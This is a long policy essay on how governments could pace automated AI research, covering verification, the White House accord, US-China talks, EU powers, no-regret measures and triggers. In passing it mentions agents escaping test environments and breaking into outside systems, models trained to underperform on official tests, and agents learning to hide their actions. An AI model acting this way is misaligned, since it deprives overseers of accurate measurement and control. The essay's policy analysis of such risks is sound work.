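The signers argued that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing even though both would be better off cooperating. In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Chan's co-authors, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). When people ask for the means to impose a slowdown that would cost them money, that is some evidence that they take the danger seriously, although the leading companies could also benefit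 from rules that held back their challengers.

Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI developers, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic could commit to the first by itself, but the other two require competitors to agree and governments to help.

One way to slow development is to require a developer to meet safety conditions before it continues, for example by showing that it can monitor its automated research reliably. The developer would have a good reason to invest in safety, because solving the problem sooner would let it resume sooner. This approach suits dangers that the developer can fix, such as an agent that escapes its test environment.

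A limit on how much capabilities can grow in a given period would give hospitals and software companies time to prepare for what models could do once they were widely available. They might need that time even if the developer had perfect control of its models, and a safety condition might not provide it.

Growth is hard to measure accurately enough to enforce the limit. If a law had barred developers from progressing at more than twice their earlier pace, METR could not have determined whether Anthropic had broken it. METR's estimate for the company was 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, even with access to internal data. A developer could also train its models to do badly on the official tests, or improve them mainly at skills the tests didn't cover.

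A regulator could instead limit things that are easier to count, such as training compute or the number of research agents a developer runs. But better software would let the developer do more within those limits. The regulator would have to tighten them regularly and would need good estimates of progress to know by how much. A practical rule might use several measures and require the developer to pause for a review when any of them rose sharply. Reviewers could catch a large acceleration even if they misjudged the exact rate of progress.

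### Agreements that competitors can check

An agreement could slow automated research only if the verification tools that Chan and colleagues want could establish how many advanced chips each side had, where the chips were, and how much of their computing time went to AI research. Hidden data centres would undermine the counts and locations. Measuring the time spent on research is difficult because a research agent and a customer's coding agent can run on the same chips in much the same way.

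An agreement between American developers would be much easier to check than one between the US and China, because one government could inspect every site and punish violations, but it would be less useful if the strongest competitor were abroad. For agreements between countries, Chan and colleagues suggest starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information about incidents and agreeing on which early warning signs to report. They also recommend war games, and want countries to clarify whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated research. Clear warnings might prevent a miscalculation, but a threat to attack another country's data centres could start the conflict the agreement was meant to prevent.

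### What pacing could cost

Slowing AI research could delay its benefits. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion might bring medical cures forward by years or even decades, so people could die waiting for them if research slows. How much harm a pause does depends partly on which account is right. If trials and institutional change take most of the time, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, delaying better models by a few months would do relatively little harm. It would do more if better models could soon do much of the economy's work, as Erdil and Barnett expect.

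Governments could reduce this downside by controlling the pace of AI research without restricting other uses of AI. They could also encourage work on neglected problems with prizes, tax incentives, shares of computing power or advance market commitments (promises to buy a product if someone develops it).

Powers to slow development are also open to abuse. The US has already intervened using laws written for other purposes. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it, according to Fortune (2026). These interventions show that a government can act quickly against a frontier developer, and why companies might fear officials who can decide which products reach the market. They concerned access to finished models, so a government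 would need further measures to control research inside a developer.

A law for pacing AI could require officials to publish their criteria, apply them to every comparable developer and justify each order in court. Orders could expire after a few weeks unless the legislature renewed them. These rules would make it harder for officials to hold back every company except a political ally, though the short expiry would let a developer wait out a weak order.

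The objection about foreign rivals is harder to answer. Suppose one country is four months ahead and stops all progress. A rival progressing at today's pace would catch up in four months, but one that had automated its research and was moving ten times as fast would need only 12 days. A unilateral pause is therefore much less risky before rivals have automated their research than afterwards.

Whether losing the lead would be worse for a country than continuing depends on the danger. A country has good reason to stay ahead if the main worry is that a rival will use AI for conquest, but being first to build the next model is no protection if the main worry is that nobody can control it. Governments will often face both dangers at once, which is why a verified agreement would help far more than a pause by one side.

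### The White House accord

The US has more direct leverage over frontier developers than any other country, but has mostly asked them to supervise themselves. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary system for government scrutiny of frontier models before release. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board.

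Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and Microsoft head Satya Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign. Amazon and Microsoft are the two largest cloud providers, so the accord leaves out much of the infrastructure a government could use to control computing power.

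The accord isn't legally enforceable, although its measures could later become law. It doesn't provide for a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose an auditor that suits it. None of the four layers limits how much research a company automates or how fast its models improve.

The companies have at least accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed on 3 December to form the internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then. Outsiders will soon be able to see whether the companies kept these promises, but a company that broke them would face embarrassment rather than a fine. The administration's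 new Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities at about the same time, and could use the report to propose binding rules.

### Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the US and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Bessent later said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

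The incident channel could keep one country from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack. But China specialist Paul Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. The White House accord creates no such legal duty, and the US government can't warn China about an incident that a company hasn't disclosed. OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in for at least 29 days before telling Australia.

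The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as a serious incident. Triolo thinks an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An incident like the Medicare break-in would meet Triolo's standard but probably not Chan's. The lower threshold would give more warning, but it could produce so many reports that officials stop paying attention.

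According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a less specific version from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi called for cooperation to "ensure that AI remains under human control". If both armed forces followed the American version, one person would find it harder to use autonomous weapons to seize power. But Bessent spoke of "major" military actions, which leaves room for disagreement, and neither side has announced a way to check compliance.

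Trump announced the joint guardrails the next day without explaining what they would cover or when negotiations would begin. In the same week, his administration was tightening chip controls and Bessent was arguing that American developers had to keep their lead. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. The dialogue is a useful start on communication, but it does not yet give either country a way to slow automated research in the other. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

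### Europe's enforcement powers

The EU has stronger legal powers over frontier models than the White House accord provides, even though the leading developers are based elsewhere. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. If OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $100 billion a year, fines of 3% would total $3 billion, compared with California's maximum penalty of $1 million.

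The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. Mätzler adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a channel for companies that build products on other developers' models. These could help the office find problems that developers don't report.

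In early November the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their agents had caused and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports her view that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. In those cases, a company can't give the Commission the information even if the law requires it to report.

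It is also unclear how early the EU can intervene. Some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't apply to models that are still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that interpretation, the EU could punish a developer after another break-in like the one at Hugging Face but might have no power to prevent it.

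Access to the European market is a strong incentive for a company that wants to sell there. It would be a weaker incentive for a developer that kept its best model for internal research, particularly if investors or its own government would make up for the lost sales. The EU therefore has more leverage if transformation comes from economic deployment, though its requests for information can still reveal something about research.

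### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries have neither a frontier developer nor a market as large as the EU's. What they can do depends on which part of the supply chain, if any, lies within their borders:

| Jurisdiction | Strongest means | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Act directly on developers, chip exports and data centres | Reluctance to bind companies that it wants to stay ahead |
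| China | Act directly on its own developers and data centres | Dependence on foreign chips, and fear of falling further behind |
| European Union | Set conditions for selling in a large market | Little control over models that developers keep internal |
| Countries that make essential chips or equipment | Restrict supply | Pressure from larger allies and customers |
| Countries that host foreign developers' data centres | Inspect sites and set conditions for operating them | Developers can move their work elsewhere |
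| Other countries | Procurement, sector rules and preparedness | Little influence over how developers do research |

A country that hosts a data centre can't always decide who may use the American chips in it, because the US restrictions of November 2026 apply to those chips abroad. Trump has also threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres in other countries. If this kept the data centres in the US, the US would control more of the world's computing power and other countries would have fewer sites to inspect.

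A country with no role in the AI supply chain can still choose what it buys. A health ministry could require its AI supplier to report incidents within a day, let the ministry's experts test major updates, and return patient data in a form that another supplier could use. A developer might refuse these terms from a small country acting alone. Several countries could offer the same contract together, so that a developer would lose more business by refusing and each country would have less drafting to do.

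If a small country made market access depend on its own tests for every model, developers might release their products there late or not at all. It could instead accept results from a trusted foreign evaluator and reserve its own tests for local questions, such as whether a medical assistant works in the national language.

Regulators can impose sector rules without the developer's consent. A financial regulator, for example, can limit what a domestic bank's agents do, wherever the model came from. These rules protect people against many harms from ordinary use. They can also make hospitals and government websites harder to break into, though they can't stop a foreign developer's agents from attacking the country during a test.

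Such a country would have little influence over whether an intelligence explosion happened and might learn about one from the news. It could still decide beforehand who would receive an incident report, who could disconnect a government system at night, and how to pay people who suddenly lost their jobs. In September 2026, Australian officials took about 36 hours to find OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal, a delay they could have avoided without any influence over OpenAI.

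## Choosing policies without knowing which account is right

A government has to divide its inspectors, money and legislative time before anyone knows whether AI will transform society through automated research or through economic deployment. It can start by asking what each measure would do if the forecast behind it were wrong.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to choose measures that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them fail, and to avoid restrictions on freedom that people could reasonably reject. They prefer this to the usual approach of multiplying the probability of each harm by its size and picking the policy with the best expected result. An insurer can do that for car accidents because it has records of many similar ones, and a poker player can do it because the rules determine the odds.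 Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither records nor fixed rules, so their probabilities are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. A policy's effects are uncertain too, and sometimes it is unclear whether it would help or harm.

### Sorting the measures

Their essay sorts policies for resilience into four groups:

- Broad protection for society covers the free press, fair labour markets and other foundations of democracy.
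- Groundwork for defence and policymaking includes research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, technical experts in government, and international cooperation.
- Direct precautions include early-warning systems, defences against known risks, incident reporting, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
- Measures suited to a normal technology include promoting competition (partly through open model releases), making AI widely available for defence, and having several regulators instead of one.

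Narayanan and Kapoor call all but the last group of measures "no regret", because they expect them to help however AI develops. The last group might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they would pursue it cautiously for now and be ready to change course.

Toner and colleagues give a shorter list of "low-regret" measures: resilience against threats that AI makes worse, "break-glass" plans for a rapid improvement in capabilities, and preparation for upheaval in the labour market. They want these because automated research would leave less time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor want much the same things because they would be useful even if research never accelerated. A government can therefore adopt the measures they share without deciding who is right.

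Strictly, a no-regret measure has to be worth its cost under either account, which is a harder test than being helpful under either. Training officials to understand AI is useful in any future, but it may be a poor choice if it takes up all the time of the few people who could be examining a new model. With that test in mind, the main measures sort roughly as follows:

| Group | Measure | If change is research-led | If change is deployment-led |
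|---|---|---|---|
| Helps under both | Fast incident reports | Reveal agents escaping control | Reveal failures in hospitals and banks |
| Helps under both | Stronger software and biological defences | Leave less for a superior model to exploit | Reduce ordinary crime and accidents |
| Helps under both | Technical experts in government | Can judge developers' reports | Can buy and regulate AI competently |
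| Helps mainly under one | Reports on research automation | Reveal an acceleration | Cost some staff time |
| Helps mainly under one | A plan for pausing research jobs | Saves time in an emergency | Stays unused |
| Helps mainly under one | Subsidies for hiring trainees | Do little about developers | Give beginners work |
| Helps under one, may harm under the other | Open release of the most capable models | Spreads research ability that nobody can recall | Gives customers more choice |
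| Helps under one, may harm under the other | More competition between frontier developers | Encourages racing | Lowers prices |
| Helps under one, may harm under the other | Restricted access to capable models | Buys time | Leaves some defenders without good tools |

Measures that help mainly under one account are like insurance in case that account is right. A plan for pausing research jobs takes a few officials some months to write and does no harm while unused. Carrying it out would be expensive, so a government should decide separately whether to do so.

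Some measures could help under either account, though in different ways. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes 23 "low-regret" ideas from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. One aim is to speed up the spread of AI by directing computing power and talent towards running models and building applications. If those resources came out of AI research, the shift would also slow the research loop. The slowdown might not last, because revenue from new users pays for more chips.

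### Open models

By 2026 the argument over open-weight models had become a dispute between companies. On 24 July, 25 of them, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, urged Washington not to restrict such models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* points out that these positions suit the companies' businesses. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Meta earns its money from advertising, and the developers that keep their weights closed sell access to their models. Because of these interests, a government should give less weight to both sides' advice.

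The case for open models is strong if change comes from economic deployment. A company that runs a model on its own computers can adapt it, and no supplier can cut off the company's access. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools to Chinese open-weight models. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater danger at present is the harm to innovation and liberty if the government favours one kind of model over another.

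Misuse is a serious drawback even then. Anthropic argued in September that the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, adds that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests.

If change is research-led, openly releasing the best models would give capable research agents to anyone with enough chips, and an agreement to slow down would have to bind everyone who could run them. A developer can correct or switch off a closed model that turns out to have dangerous goals, but not copies on other people's computers.

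Yet on the research-centric account, one company could also get too far ahead, and open models help others keep up. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, cited in *Media Monitor*, thinks the clearest argument for them is preventing a mass concentration of power. Two people who expect an intelligence explosion could therefore disagree about open models if one mainly fears losing control of AI and the other mainly fears a coup.

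Open models may be a weak check on power when a check matters most. NDTV cites an estimate that the best open models are about four months behind the closed frontier, and automated research could widen that gap. If it did, open release would spread the dangers of a capable model without giving anyone a model as capable as the best closed one.

Nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model, so a government has to decide before publication whether to hold it back. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. The most useful question is what the new model would let an attacker do that existing models and tools don't. Holding back an American model protects very little if an equally capable Chinese one is already available to download, but if the new model would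 be well ahead of anything available, a delay for testing and defence is justified under either account.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving developers the exemption from competition law that they want so that they can cooperate against theft and other security threats. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the developers' intellectual property. The paper concedes that the range of models meeting all these conditions may be narrow.

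The trade offers something to both sides, but a fixed schedule suits steady progress. A yearly release would contain about a year's worth of improvement today, but if research sped up tenfold, it would contain ten years' worth at today's pace, and evaluators would have no more time to examine it. The schedule would need a clause suspending it in that case.

### Competition and restricted access

Competition between frontier developers creates a similar conflict. It gives customers more choice and stops any one supplier from dominating, but it leaves each developer less time to test its systems. An agreement to slow AI research might also require developers to hold back products, and such agreements between rivals normally raise concerns under competition law.

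A government can avoid much of this conflict by promoting competition where it wouldn't speed up frontier research. It could make data easier to move between cloud providers, require those providers to treat customers equally, and require a second supplier for public services. These measures would all weaken a dominant company without adding another frontier developer. Subsidising a new frontier developer is harder to justify while the dispute is unresolved, because it would check the leader but also give developers another reason to hurry.

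Having several regulators involves a milder version of the same choice. They can catch one another's mistakes, and a company would find it harder to influence all of them. But in an emergency, they might wait for one another to act. A government could keep several regulators and name in advance the one that must act first.

Restricting access can give society time to prepare for a dangerous capability, but it can also leave defenders without good tools, as Hugging Face found when it had to defend itself with open models. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object that developers who don't trust their users may use the model itself to determine what is safe, and give it more data and autonomy so that it does this well. That would increase the model's power, which people who fear a loss of control want to limit.

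This is a good objection to relying on the model as its own safeguard, but it doesn't apply to a rule about who may have an account. A government that makes such a rule should also set an end date for it.

### How to divide the effort

When measures compete for the same staff and money, a government still has to decide how much to spend on overseeing developers and how much on helping society adapt. The numbers below are invented to illustrate that decision. Each number is the harm that remains after a government spends its whole budget in one of three ways, so lower is better.

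| Use of the budget | Loss if research-led | Loss if deployment-led | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on developers | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| All on adaptation | 100 | 20 | 70 |
| Split between them | 45 | 30 | 15 |

A policy's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss available in the same circumstances. If change is research-led, the split has a loss of 45 and the best policy has a loss of 30, so the split's regret is 15. If change is deployment-led, its regret is 30 minus 20, or 10. Its largest regret is therefore 15, compared with 40 for spending everything on developers and 70 for spending everything on adaptation. A government with no idea which account was more likely could choose the split for this reason alone.

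A government willing to estimate a probability can compare expected losses. If p is the probability that change is research-led, the expected loss is:

- 60 − 30p for spending everything on developers
- 20 + 80p for spending everything on adaptation
- 30 + 15p for the split

The split has the lowest expected loss when p, the chance of research-led change, is between about 0.15 and 0.67. Below that range, spending everything on adaptation is better, and above it, spending everything on developers is better. Someone who puts the chance at 20% and someone who puts it at 60% could therefore support the same budget.

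This result depends on the losses assumed for the split. If they were exactly halfway between those of the other two policies, at 65 and 40, the split's expected loss would also be halfway between theirs and could never be lower than both. All three policies would have the same expected loss when p is about 0.36, and at any other value one of the other two would be better than the split. The split would still have the smallest maximum regret, at 35, but a government trying to minimise expected loss would have no reason to choose it.

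The expected-loss case for splitting the budget therefore depends on diminishing returns, meaning that the first part of the budget achieves more than the rest. In the original table, spending half the budget on developers cuts the research-led loss from 100 to 45, while spending the other half there too cuts it only to 30. That seems realistic for some work, since the first auditor inside a developer would probably learn much more than the fiftieth.

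Other work achieves little until it reaches a certain size, which is the strongest argument that hedging spreads effort too thin. A half-built payment system may pay nobody, and an inspectorate with too few experts may approve paperwork without checking it. If the split's losses were 80 and 50 for this reason, it would never have the lowest expected loss. Its largest regret would be 50, worse than the 40 from spending everything on developers. A government should therefore fund fewer projects if funding more would leave all of them too small to work.

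The best choice also depends on how harmful research-led change would be. If it were ten times as harmful as the table assumes, the losses in that column would be 300, 1,000 and 450. The split would then have the lowest expected loss only when p was between about 0.02 and 0.17, and spending everything on developers would have the smallest maximum regret. Much of the disagreement over budgets may therefore be about how bad an intelligence explosion would be, rather than how likely it is.

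Narayanan and Kapoor raise another objection to hedging. They write in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that their view and *AI 2027* are both coherent accounts of how technology affects society, and that mixing them risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They add that if their view is wrong, it is probably entirely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

That is a fair warning against averaging two forecasts, but hedging doesn't require believing the average. A household can buy fire insurance without believing that its house will half burn down. Policies can still contradict each other. A government that subsidised the open release of frontier models while planning to recall them in an emergency would waste one effort or the other. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider common ground on policy more important than shared beliefs, and expect even the relatively easy measures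 to be a huge challenge in practice.

### What the two camps have agreed on

The fullest attempt at common ground so far is the article that Narayanan and Kapoor published in Asterisk in November 2025 with three *AI 2027* authors. It grew out of conversations at CSET's workshop and elsewhere, and the researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft. Some of the participants had spent two days at the workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

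All five authors expect AI to be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and cheaper. Before then, they expect automating one part of AI research to leave another as the bottleneck, so progress would speed up but not dramatically. They also agree that AI would stop being normal if strong AGI arrived within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.

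They disagree about when that might happen. The three *AI 2027* forecasters gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

The policy agreements go further than a promise to keep talking:

- Current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions.
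- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent researchers should have legal protection.
- Governments should build the expertise to evaluate models and to coordinate defences that AI companies can't put in place themselves.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because it helps defenders.
- Governments should be on the lookout for a secret intelligence explosion.

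Each camp accepts something usually associated with the other. *AI 2027* supports wider adoption, and Narayanan and Kapoor support audits during training even though they expect most risks to come from deployment. The shared list is therefore a good place for a legislature to start.

But the article takes no position on open models, competition between developers or limits on the pace of research, where the two accounts conflict most. Its authors also disagree about whether people could control strong AGI without first solving alignment. The ban on AI controlling a technology company would be hard to apply to a developer that gradually lets its agents do most of the research, because somebody would have to decide when the agents' help had become control.

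### Why new evidence may not settle the dispute

A government might hope to hedge for a year or two and then switch to whichever account the evidence supported. Toner and colleagues found that this may not work, because people interpret the same data through different ideas of how automation proceeds. They describe four:

- In an explosion, AI takes over more and more research, and each improvement speeds up the next.
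- In a fizzle, AI also takes over more and more research, but its extra output is too small to keep the improvements coming.
- With a lasting bottleneck, AI writes code and runs experiments but can't do some other essential task, so people continue to set the pace.
- With an expanding pie, every round of automation creates new kinds of work that only people can do.

In all four, AI's share of today's research tasks rises at first, so a report that agents now lead a quarter of a company's research is consistent with each of them. If nobody has seen a bottleneck yet, there may not be one, or progress may not have reached it.

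The Asterisk article gives another reason to expect little help from early evidence. The two camps make similar predictions for the next few years, so events that match those predictions can't show which camp is right.

People also disagree about which facts matter when judging forecasts that have already come due, even when those facts don't conflict. A post on the newsletter Second Thoughts cites the *AI 2027* team's own estimate that events had moved about 65% as fast as predicted, which sounds like a moderate delay. The post argues that the most important part of the forecast was how much AI would speed up its own development, which the team estimated had reached only 17% of the predicted level. A commenter replied that the post's examples of businesses struggling to use AI should count for little beside the "insane revenue trend".

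Narayanan and Kapoor say their view shouldn't change much with each new model. Interest in their essay surged when GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. They wrote in AI as Normal Technology that this was a mistake, since they expect AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities advance quickly. For the same reason, they said, a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view. This is consistent, but it means they can't use model releases to settle which account is right.

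Better shared measurements may still narrow the gap. Narayanan and Helen Toner both co-authored *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), which favours testing AI on real tasks outside the laboratory. In a newsletter post of the same name, Kapoor and colleagues report that an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with just two errors, one of which required a person to intervene. They told Apple a month before publishing the result because it suggested that AI could flood the store with junk apps, a risk Apple could prepare for whether or not it expected an intelligence explosion.

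### Triggers and prepared powers

A government can do the same on a larger scale with triggers. A trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that brings a prepared policy into force. People who disagree about where AI is heading may still agree on how to respond to a particular event, especially before they know whose predictions it will contradict.

A usable trigger specifies what officials will observe, who decides that it has happened, what follows and when the response lapses. These examples and their thresholds are only illustrations:

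| What officials observe | Who decides | What follows | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's models improve 1.5 times as fast as before | A technical agency, using independent estimates | Monthly reports, and outside tests before new internal uses | After six months, unless the legislature renews it |
| An agent breaks into an outside system | The agency's duty officer | Notice to the victim and a pause in similar runs | When an outside reviewer accepts the repair, or after 30 days unless a court extends it |
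| A model gives novices substantial help in making a pathogen | Health and security agencies | A delay in open release, and money for countermeasures | On a fixed date, unless new tests justify an extension |
| Income from work falls sharply within three months | The statistics office, using a formula | Emergency payments | When income has recovered for six months |

Benchmarks alone would make poor triggers because real work is messier than a test. 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks* summarises the indicators that METR's Ajeya Cotra considers most important: observed productivity gains, automated decisions inside AI companies, and rigorous tests of AI's effects in the real world. Much of this information would have to come from developers, so a company that failed to report should be treated as having crossed the threshold to prevent it from avoiding the trigger by staying silent.

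The developer also shouldn't decide whether its own trigger has been met. Anthropic and OpenAI both made that decision themselves in 2026, when each had a great deal of money at stake.

The more harm a false alarm would do, the more certain officials should be before they act. Suppose a response prevents 50 units of harm if the danger is real and causes 2 if it isn't. The response is worthwhile if the probability of real danger is above about 4%, or 2 divided by 52. If a false alarm causes 20 units of harm, the probability has to be above about 29%. Extra reporting and outside tests should therefore start on weak evidence, while a long pause in research should require much stronger evidence. With a single threshold for every measure, officials would pause research too readily or start reporting and testing too late.

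### When the trigger comes too late

Even a well-chosen trigger can fire after the best time to act. If the first trigger in the table had depended on METR's investigation of Anthropic, it would have fired about 13 months after the acceleration began. If progress were ten times as fast as it is today, more than two years' worth of progress at the current rate would occur during the 11-week investigation alone.

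Some delay is unavoidable because a few good months can be chance. Officials can reduce it by collecting data continuously, so that when a warning comes they can decide what to do without first having to investigate. They can also start a provisional response at once and end it if the developer shows that the alarm was false. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for likely security breaches works much the same way.

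Triggers don't work for measures that take years to put in place. Chan and colleagues warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards would come too late if governments began work on them only after extremely advanced AI had arrived. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) similarly argue against leaving every problem to a future superintelligent AI, because some solutions are feasible only before an intelligence explosion. Their examples are agreements to share power and the reform of slow institutions. Everyone has some reason to agree to share power while nobody knows who will come out ahead, but the eventual winner would have much less reason to agree afterwards.

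A government therefore has to build a power before it needs to use it. It can pass the law, hire the staff and rehearse the procedure now, and leave only the final decision until the trigger is met. If the power still existed only on paper at that point, the government would have to hire staff during an emergency.

### Powers that outlast their reason

Emergency powers are easier to create than to end. National emergencies in the US expire after a year unless the president renews them, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than four decades. An expiry date gives little protection if the person who holds the power also decides whether to keep it.

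For AI, the legislature should therefore vote on any renewal of a power, and only after the agency has presented new evidence instead of repeating the original warning. Otherwise, officials would be tempted to keep the power because it was useful for something else.

Preparing powers in advance answers part of Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to extraordinary intervention. A legislature that debates a narrow power in a calm year can limit it and hear from the people it would affect. A president who improvises after a disaster is likely to use whatever old law is available. But having a power ready makes abuse easier, so a country with weak courts or a compliant legislature has reason to prepare fewer of them.

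Letting measures lapse by default is also risky, because the sign that triggered them can disappear while the problem remains. Incident reports could fall, for example, because agents had learned to hide their actions. Reporting duties should therefore last longer than restrictions on research. They burden developers much less, and without them the legislature could not tell whether it was safe to let the restrictions end.
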